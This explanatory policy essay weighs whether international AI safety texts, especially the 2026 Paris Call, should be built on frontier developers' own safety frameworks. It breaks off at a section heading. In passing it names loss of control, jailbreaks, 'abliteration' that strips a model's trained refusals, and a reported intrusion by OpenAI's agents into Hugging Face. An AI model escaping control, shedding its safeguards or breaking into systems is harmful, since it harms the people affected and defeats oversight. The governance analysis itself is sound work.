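# The case for building international AI standards on developer-originated safety practice

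## What it means to build international AI texts on company practice

International texts on AI safety are the declarations, codes and commitments in which governments and AI companies set out how to manage the dangers of the most capable AI models. The recurring dangers are help with biological or chemical weapons, automated hacking, and AI systems that escape the control of the people who run them. Governments began producing these texts in 2023, and much of what they wrote down was what a handful of companies already did or had promised to do. Writing an existing practice into a shared text is called codification, and people disagree sharply about whether it was a sound way to begin.

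The companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Because the same model drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, its developers cannot determine its abilities from a specification and have to test it. Most of the safety practice that later reached international texts follows from this need for testing.

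### What the companies do

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a "responsible scaling policy", and OpenAI calls its own a "preparedness framework". The idea came partly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which put it forward in 2023. The first company policy followed that September. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve, which it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

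The twelve policies have less in common than their shared label suggests. METR checked them for nine elements. Every policy includes safeguards on released models, some arrangement for accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, so that poor testing does not make the model look less capable than it is. Only six policies (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, G42's and Microsoft's) contain all nine elements. Cohere's is mostly about malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real harms but not catastrophes. The company practice that matters for international texts is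 therefore that of perhaps half a dozen firms.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, which a company runs before or after release. To evaluate a model for biological weapons risk, testers may write questions with biologists and compare the model's answers with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. When Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, it ran an uplift trial and tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Third-party evaluation is testing or auditing by people the company does not employ.

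Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other computers without the company's filters and usage monitoring. Companies guard against this by restricting which staff can access the files and by watching for attempts to copy them out. Eleven of the twelve policies cover weight security, and the protection is meant to increase with the model's abilities because more dangerous models attract more capable thieves.

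OpenAI's framework ties the safeguards it requires to capability thresholds. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) who is trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done using the tools available in 2021, so a model that merely repeats a textbook does not count. If evaluations show that a model has reached this level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model, and it must apply suitable security controls during development. The higher "Critical" threshold covers a model that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI must have safeguards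 during development, whatever its plans for release.

OpenAI judged in 2025 that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices this kind of help. People at OpenAI set that threshold, and they also decide whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Much of the argument over codification is about what happens to those three decisions when the practice moves into a public text.

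### Four kinds of text

A voluntary commitment is a public promise. A company that breaks it may damage its reputation but faces no penalty under the commitment itself. One example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

A code of practice is longer and more specific, and often has a public authority behind it. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet binding obligations in the EU's AI Act. Technical standards specify how to do or measure something, and are written by expert committees in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They gain force mainly when a law, regulator or contract refers to them. A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and has an enforcer and penalties.

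Commitments and codes of conduct are soft law, meaning agreed rules without legal force. When such a rule becomes binding law, it is said to harden. Capability thresholds, which began in company policies, have already partly hardened. Signatories of the EU code must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds, and to comply with it. In both cases the company still has a large part in choosing the thresholds.

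The main texts since 2023 are these:

| Date | Text | Who produced it | Who signed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US government with the companies | Seven US developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; eight more companies that September | None |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 governments | Endorsed by G7 leaders; no company signatures at adoption | None |
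| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | UK and South Korean governments | Sixteen companies, then four more | None |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts under the European Commission | Most large Western developers; Meta declined | Voluntary, but a route to compliance with the binding AI Act |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | France as host, with participants in the meeting | States, companies and civil-society groups | None |
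| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, among others | None |

The United States also returned to the subject in September 2026 with a White House accord. The Dumfries House Principles are the newest text and have the most unusual origin. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* traces them to a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland two months earlier.

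### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Paris Call is short, and its wording shows how governments adopt company practice and add to it. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026, with about fifty participants attending in person or by video. The official versions are the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

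In the preamble, the signatories credit the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting in Evian, a United Nations Security Council session in September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The list omits the EU code and the AI Act, the only instruments of the period with a European enforcer. The signatories then name the matters on which they want quick results, which in the French and Dutch versions are transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version leaves out verification, a substantive omission because verification would let an outsider check the other three.

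Policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". This phrase may refer to the companies' own safety frameworks or to international texts such as the Seoul commitments. The difference is small in practice, because companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so both readings lead back to company frameworks. The listed dangers are misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, growing autonomy, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and loss of control. Both kinds of misuse are standard in company frameworks. Fewer companies treat misalignment or loss of control as a separate category, though Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI do.

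The signatories go further than the companies on publication. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public shared repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and the results of stress tests. Companies had published test results before, but each in its own way, which makes the results hard to compare, so a common format would be an improvement. The main weakness is that the signatories did not settle who decides which findings are sensitive.

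The Call's strongest sentence is on accountability. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. A company's own framework gives no state that role. But the sentence creates no standard. The signatories mostly had to obey existing national standards anyway, and they have nothing to comply with where no authority has set one. The word "recognized" would also allow an authority to approve a standard that the companies wrote.

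Policy makers also recognise a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They say such laws would protect the people harmed and give AI companies legal certainty. This goes beyond company practice, since no firm can write its own liability law, but policy makers have only recognised the need and have set no deadline.

The developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, as the leading ones already did. Their commitment on outside testing is more cautious. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording directly codifies existing practice, since a company that gives outsiders a week of access before a release can continue to do so and still meet the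 commitment. It also fits poorly with the sentence on accountability, which includes third-party evaluation without these qualifications. The signatories left open which of the two governs.

The promise of shutdown mechanisms is more substantial. Developers commit to fail-safe ways of restricting, pausing or shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is important because a developer's most capable model may be used inside the company for months before the public sees it. Of the twelve company frameworks METR reviewed, nine already had conditions for halting release and eight for halting development. The Call adds a commitment to have the means to halt, but it doesn't require signatories to use them at any particular level of danger. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models, which anyone may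 download and run.

Open-weight models have their own clause. In it, developers acknowledge the risk when someone removes a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which strips out a model's trained refusals by altering its internals. They also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development for research and innovation. The clause imposes no duty, but its inclusion is notable because several signatories have businesses built on open models.

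On internal governance, developers say they are "committed to working on" a clear structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight. The EU code already sets out the first two in more detail. DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, explains in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that a signatory must assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. It must then give those people staff, money, information and computing power. The Paris wording is looser, and a company could meet it by discussing a structure without setting one up. According to the same analysis, these governance measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries, so some of what AI companies contributed did not originate with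 them.

The third commitment covers information sharing and early warning. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential. They recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, so that governments and companies classify incidents in the same way and share news of serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI systems and warning signs of worse incidents. They are less ambitious about cooperation, agreeing only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The firmest promise in this part comes from the governments, which commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which company employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. A company cannot credibly provide such channels for complaints about itself, so this is a clear case of a state adding something to company practice.

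### Who signed, and who did not

Reports of the signatories differ slightly. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Canadian government listed the same six and noted that the Call remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian list includes ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI. There were also four civil-society signatories, including SaferAI and LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

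Neither the United States nor China signed the Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA did not sign, and there is no Chinese developer on either list. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Google does not seem to object to voluntary texts in general, since it accepted the Dumfries House Principles a few weeks later.

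The other six companies on the Canadian list were not among METR's twelve. Some are hardly frontier developers. Synthesia makes AI video, and Hugging Face is best known as a platform for sharing models. The Call commits firms without a published framework to promises like those of the leaders, as its supporters would hope. But several of the companies with the most computing power, and the two states where most frontier development happens, remain outside it.

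CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. CeSIA is a Paris non-profit that advises institutions on major AI risks, and it shares the Call's aim of controlling them. Stanciuc also noted that there are no shared risk limits. The companies have agreed to assess danger and to be able to stop, but they have not agreed on a level of danger at which all of them would have to stop.

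CeSIA's other work suggests what it would count as adequate enforcement. CeSIA (2025) promoted a call for an international agreement on "red lines", on the ground that separate national efforts cannot manage a technology that crosses borders. In its July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures*, CeSIA described the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models: to demand documents, have models evaluated, impose corrective measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It had joined Bengio and others in an open letter pressing the Commission to apply its rules. Bengio's own organisation also signed the Paris Call, which suggests that some people who want enforcement see no contradiction in accepting a voluntary text in the meantime.

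The complaint is hard to dispute on the Call's wording, which includes no penalties, no deadlines and no body to judge compliance. The best reply is that the Call did not need these everywhere, because France, Finland and the Netherlands are EU members, and the promise to comply with national authorities refers to regulators who can already impose penalties. But this leaves enforcement to those regulators and does nothing for countries that have no such regulator.

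Supporters of basing rules on company practice say it sets a minimum that every covered company must meet, including those that would otherwise do less. They often add that each text becomes the starting point for a stricter one and is hard to loosen. Opponents see regulatory capture, in which rules are steered toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Both sides can cite the Paris Call, which within a few lines promises both state oversight and the continuation of existing arrangements. Legislators, standards bodies or independent scientists could write such rules instead, as could self-regulatory organisations like those that some older industries run or fund to set and enforce rules for their members. But without the companies' practice there might have been no text. The question is whether basing a text on that practice makes it better or worse than the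 alternatives that were really available.

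## The case for starting from what developers already do

Defenders of the current texts argue that a government which wants rules for frontier models soon should begin with the testing and security work that a few developers already do, because nobody else has a working version to copy. They seldom claim that companies make good lawmakers. Their four arguments concern knowledge, a minimum standard for every firm, a common vocabulary, and a ratchet from voluntary rules to law. Each has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

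### Knowledge

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, described the problem behind the knowledge argument. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside academics and think-tank researchers. They pointed out that a model can acquire dangerous abilities that its developers neither expected nor noticed, and that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. A legislator therefore cannot simply ban a dangerous component, as with a toxic paint. The rule has to refer to tests, and the argument goes on from there:

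1. A rule about dangerous abilities is only as good as the tests behind it.
2. To learn which tests give a usable answer, what they cost and which safeguards break, people need unreleased models, a lot of computing power and records of how customers use the product.
3. Only frontier developers have all of these.
4. Drafters without this knowledge will require the wrong tests, or tests that are out of date by the time the rule takes effect.

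In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball lists seven safety tasks for which, he says, only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security vulnerabilities, hardening models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), monitoring usage for illicit requests and giving governments early access for national security tests.

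A regulator who tries to stop jailbreaks by requiring a filter against questions about biological weapons must decide how many harmless questions from biology students the filter may block, and how much extra computing it may use on each request. A company that runs such a filter has those numbers from live traffic, but a regulator starting from nothing would have to guess them. Ball also gives an example of drafters falling behind. Many legal thresholds relied on characteristics of the model, such as the computing power used to train it. Developers then began to improve existing models with large amounts of further training in reasoning, and many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models even though they were plainly at the frontier.

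In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania's law school apply similar reasoning to private technical standards, which they say draw on the people closest to the technology. They admit that those with the deepest expertise often have interests that diverge from the public's, while those who best represent the public tend to lack the technical skill. But they argue that private standards should be compared with regulation as it actually works. They cite the economist Harold Demsetz, who called it a "nirvana" fallacy to reject an arrangement because it falls short of an ideal that nobody can build. Comparing private standards with actual regulation is the right test, but the standards they defend come from open committees in which companies sit with academics and civil society, so their argument gives much less support to a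 framework that one company wrote for itself.

The knowledge argument is stronger on how to measure danger than on how much danger to accept. Experience with the models helps a company like OpenAI judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Where to put the threshold is partly a judgement about how much risk the public should carry, and engineers have no special authority on that. Fathom, an AI governance organisation where Ball was a fellow, makes the same distinction. Its *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that private firms are indispensable for closing a technical gap, but that only government can close a democratic one.

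Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to require registration and reporting so that regulators could see into frontier development for themselves. A government with that power could learn what the companies know without copying what they do. The case for starting from developers' practice therefore also assumes, though its proponents don't always say so, that governments cannot get the information this way or cannot get it in time.

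The argument would fail if researchers outside the companies had tests as good as the companies' own when governments drafted the texts. It would also fail if the companies' practice did not work, for instance because their evaluations regularly missed abilities that other people then found. A milder problem is that a company can have the knowledge and leave it out of the text. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a US federal law. The blueprint was far more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods or threshold levels.

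### A floor under the careless

The argument for a floor concerns the firms that do the least safety work. During the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, described the incentive problem in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* as a prisoner's dilemma. All companies would be better off if everyone tested carefully, but a firm that skips testing moves faster and spends less, which puts pressure on its rivals to skip it too. A written minimum sets the same requirement for every firm and so reduces the reward for skipping.

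A minimum standard based on existing practice comes with proof that firms can meet it. When a regulator proposes a new duty, companies commonly object that nobody could comply, or only at ruinous cost. That objection is hard to sustain when a competitor has already done what the rule requires and still released its model. Wildeford calls this kind of demonstration "crucial" for later law because it provides evidence that a rule is workable and will not backfire. His example of a rule that did backfire is the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that environmentalists want.

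Such a floor would affect even some of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared, since not all of them define capability thresholds or conditions for halting development. A standard based on the fuller policies would require new measures from those firms, and many more from developers with no policy at all. Ball expects some of this to happen anyway, because the leading firms' habits tend to become the benchmark for their industry. If he is right, the argument for a floor is somewhat weaker, since careless developers would catch up without a standard.

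The proof of feasibility also has limits. A company with billions in revenue may be able to afford a practice that a small one cannot, and Ball worries that fixed thresholds will eventually apply to smaller firms that cannot comply. The proof also covers only what some developer already does. If a government wants all developers to stop at an agreed level of danger, which no company has ever done jointly with its rivals, companies can again object that the rule is not feasible, and they can now cite an official text as evidence of what is reasonable. A defender could fairly reply that without the text, companies would have raised this objection against every rule, but that does not help with the rules that matter most as models improve.

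Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation "an important first step" but judged it unlikely to give sufficient protection by itself. To hold companies to the standards, they suggested either a supervisory authority with power to impose sanctions or a requirement for licences to release, and perhaps even to develop, frontier models.

The floor argument would fail if signatories tested and protected their models no more than before, if the only signatories were firms that already met the standard, or if the leaders sank to the written minimum once it existed. The evidence on who signs is mixed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all stayed out of the Paris Call, but had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House accord six weeks earlier. A voluntary text can bring in firms that stay out of other such texts, at least in their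 home country.

### Shared terms

Suppose OpenAI and another company each report that a new model gives novices "no meaningful help" with a biological weapon. OpenAI measures help against the tools people had in 2021. If the other company measures it against today's search engines and chatbots, its model could be considerably more dangerous and still fit the same description. A government would learn very little from comparing the two reports.

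The vocabulary argument starts from governments' need to compare firms, and to compare what other countries tell them about firms. They cannot do so until everyone measures the same things under the same names. The quickest way to get common names is to adopt those the companies already use, because they have built their testing around them. Mueller and Yoo argue more generally that standards reduce uncertainty between parties by creating shared expectations, whereas broad principles such as fairness or accountability give little guidance on how to build a system. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the next task as making safety practices interoperable across organisations and jurisdictions, so that work done under one authority counts under another.

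Two company heads made a version of this argument to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, at a meeting convened by France. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for fast incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He said the standards should not lock in incumbents and should support developers of both open and closed models.

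Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than Altman by proposing a ban that states could put in a treaty. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his proposals: narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; evaluation and verification systems with which states could assess frontier models and check each other's commitments; and common global standards for testing for misuse and loss of control, with a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Altman's requests were mostly about measuring and communicating, but Amodei's verification systems depend on agreed measures too, so both men needed the common vocabulary first.

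Neither Altman nor Amodei asked the Council to adopt the companies' own frameworks. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and Amodei called the management of these risks "bigger than any one company". ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports both statements and notes that each company had released new models in the week since its call to slow down. The day before the meeting, President Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. Because the companies' home government opposed binding rules, agreed measurements were among the few things they could still ask for.

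The companies have an interest in seeing their own terms adopted, since the firm whose terms become official has less to change. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to contribute to emerging best practice and to take it into account, so they helped to write what they would later follow. But people without that interest also support shared terms. Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who spoke before Altman, asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Outsiders could compare these records even if the companies used different labels, so Delangue's idea is an alternative to a shared vocabulary as well as a supplement.

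This argument would fail if a competent government evaluator read the reports that two companies published under the same text and still could not tell which model is more dangerous or which company protects its model better. It would also be weaker if standards committees had supplied equally good terms at about the same time, because then nobody would have needed the companies' version.

### From soft law to hard law

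The ratchet argument depends on two claims that need different support. The first is that governments can agree on soft law sooner than on hard law, and the second is that soft law later becomes hard law instead of weakening.

The standard account of hard and soft law is *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study international institutions. They treat hardness as a matter of degree. Law is hard when its obligations are binding and precise and the parties delegate interpretation and enforcement to a court or similar body. Weakening any of these three features makes it softer. States often prefer a softer agreement because it is easier to negotiate and restricts their freedom less. It also suits uncertain subjects, since the parties can find out how an arrangement works before they commit to it fully.

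AI fits this description well. In 2023, nobody knew what a good capability test looked like, and governments disagreed about whether to regulate at all. Hardening can also happen in stages along the three dimensions. The Paris Call is soft on all of them. The EU code is still voluntary, but it is much more precise and is backed by a regulator.

Abbott and Snidal give less help with the second half. They regard soft law as useful in itself, not only as a step toward binding law, so their account explains why a nonbinding declaration like the Paris Call is possible but does not predict that a law will follow. Defenders need specific mechanisms to support that prediction, and they offer four.

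Legislators can copy the practice into a statute. Wildeford describes the usual sequence as individual company policies, then commitments agreed with governments, then industry best practice, and finally binding rules if firms don't follow the best practice or it proves insufficient. He says the last step may add requirements that companies never volunteered, and gives aviation as the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly recommends "establishing consensus safeguards today, learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve".

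Courts can use developers' existing safety practices without waiting for a legislature. In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and often looks at what similar firms do. Wildeford, drawing on work by the legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe and Ketan Ramakrishnan with Markus Anderljung, gives the example of a company whose model creates a computer worm that causes widespread damage. If most frontier developers run a test that would have caught the problem and this one did not, the victims have a much better case. The practice has to be common but need not be universal. A company that followed a poor custom will cite it in its defence, but American courts can reject that defence, as in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, when a court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios even though few tugs carried them.

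Government purchasing is a third route, and it needs neither a new law nor a lawsuit. A ministry that buys AI services can require every supplier to meet a named standard as a condition of the contract.

The last route by which voluntary rules can become binding is liability for broken public promises. Many countries forbid businesses to deceive their customers, so a company that publishes a safety policy and ignores it may be breaking consumer law even if the policy was voluntary. This works only if the company makes the promise in public. Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, raised this problem in August 2026 over a White House plan for voluntary model testing. The plan and its results were reportedly to stay secret. In Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), he asked whether a lab that made a false safety claim and still got the government's approval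 would remain liable for the damage. If not, the plan would weaken this route.

The claim that the ratchet does not slip back is the weakest part of the argument, and Wildeford provides some evidence against it. In 2018, after employees protested over a military project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In early 2025 it dropped the commitment, citing competition and geopolitics. Any company can drop a voluntary commitment, and Wildeford thinks the consequences are small unless governments and the public are watching. Speed is another problem. Aviation had decades to move from voluntary standards to law, and other industries learned from disasters such as the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Wildeford doubts that AI will allow decades to adapt or a disaster that society can survive and learn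 from.

A critic of private governance writing in The Dispatch describes how voluntary rules could prevent binding ones. If private bodies do the work, governments have less reason to keep in touch with experts and learn what is happening, so they become less able to legislate when they need to. The ratchet argument would fail if evidence showed that this happens, that voluntary texts displaced laws legislatures were otherwise ready to pass, or that governments loosened the texts as often as they tightened them.

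### Law afterwards, or private rules instead

The defenders agree on where to start and disagree on where to end up. Their main proposals divide the work between industry and government in different ways:

| Proposal | Who writes the detailed rules | What government does |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Companies, government and outside experts together | Enforces them, possibly through licences |
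| Wildeford | Companies at first | Turns proven practice into law and adds to it where needed |
| Ball | Private bodies that compete with one another | Authorises and oversees the bodies, and protects certified firms from some lawsuits |
| Mueller and Yoo | Open standards committees | Supports the process without making the standards binding |

A self-regulatory organisation would fall between Wildeford's and Ball's positions. The usual example is the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. An article in Lawfare recommends a version for AI in which the industry's rules would be binding but the government could approve or change them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-like body in July 2026. By September,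 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Support for the idea does not follow the usual political lines. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), from Cato, rejects a simple transfer of the model, although Cato might be expected to favour industry-run rules.

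Londoño (2026) leans towards self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the September accord a positive step in many ways because it charts a path towards a standard of self-regulation, though the accord leaves other questions open. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In a separate newspaper article, Londoño warned against rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology before people fully understand its benefits. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues instead that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

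Ball is harder to place, and he is not simply an opponent of regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for statutes that cover large developers as companies, whatever models they sell. The private bodies he proposes would also need a statute to authorise them. He doubts that a central government regulator can write and update the detailed rules fast enough. He wants several private bodies so that different approaches can compete. Companies might then choose the most lenient one, so he includes safeguards against that.

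Ball's clearest difference from people who want law to follow is in what he offers the companies. Developers that opt in and meet the higher standard would be protected from tort liability (civil suits for damages) when users misuse their models. The protection gives firms a reason to join without compelling them. It also stops people from suing those developers over one of the most likely kinds of harm, so Ball's scheme conflicts with the ratchet argument. Perhaps surprisingly for a company that would benefit, Anthropic (2026) said in its June proposal for a federal law that compliance should not bring immunity, a safe harbour or any presumption against liability under state law. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would also require frontier developers to test their models and engage an independent evaluator, with penalties that rise with repeated violations.

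OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules, including alignment tests that a model must pass before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In a September 2026 statement, the company also promised to build industry standards with other labs now, "with or without government support". These positions are compatible if the industry standards are a draft for Congress, though the standards become the rules if Congress does nothing.

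The defenders would judge the same outcome differently. If the Paris Call and the White House accord are still voluntary in ten years but most companies follow them, Mueller and Yoo could count that as a success. Wildeford would have to count it as a failure, because he thinks competition will eventually lead companies to break any promise that nobody enforces. The Paris Call is compatible with both views, since its signatories accept standards that national authorities have either established or merely recognised.

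## The case that companies should not write the rules

Critics accept much of what defenders say about the companies' expertise but object to letting them draft the rules. In their account, a few companies chose safety practices they could accept, published them, and then helped governments copy them into codes and declarations. The resulting rules require little that those companies weren't already doing, but cost smaller competitors more. Legislators who want stricter rules now have to explain why the agreed version isn't good enough. This can happen without bribery, they argue, as long as officials need the companies' knowledge and the companies bring them a finished draft.

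### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this suspicion in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He asked why the American oil industry had settled for import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, instead of seeking cash from the Treasury. He answered that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, whereas a restriction keeps the gain for existing firms. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it.

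Stigler tested his theory on the limits that states set on truckloads in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds on a truck that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 on one that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were long enough that trucks threatened the railways less.

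In AI, the obvious candidate for this kind of barrier is a safety requirement that only a large company can afford. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, regulators who know less than the firms, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all of them. But in one of Stigler's cases, politics favoured small firms. The government gave the smallest oil refiners import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. Exemptions for small or open-source AI developers may follow the same pattern.

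The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Later writers attached it to his idea and used it freely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think they used it too freely. Almost any regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss reserve the word for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture then has to do the following:

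1. Say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that evidence or argument could prove the claim wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither an industry's motive nor its approval of its rules is enough to meet the test. Carpenter and Moss apply this even to the most quoted document in the field. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it would protect the railways against "hasty and crude legislation". Critics now fear something very similar from voluntary AI texts. But the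 letter proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to serve the railways, and historians still have to show that it did.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or replaced it entirely. A critic who proves weak capture of an AI text therefore has not shown that governments should have gone without it. Defenders could concede weak capture and still argue for the text as a minimum standard.

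Capture can also loosen rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. One of their examples is federal preemption, in which a national rule overrides state ones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss write that most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned this kind of weakening rather than the barriers to entry that worried Stigler.

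### How companies influence AI policy

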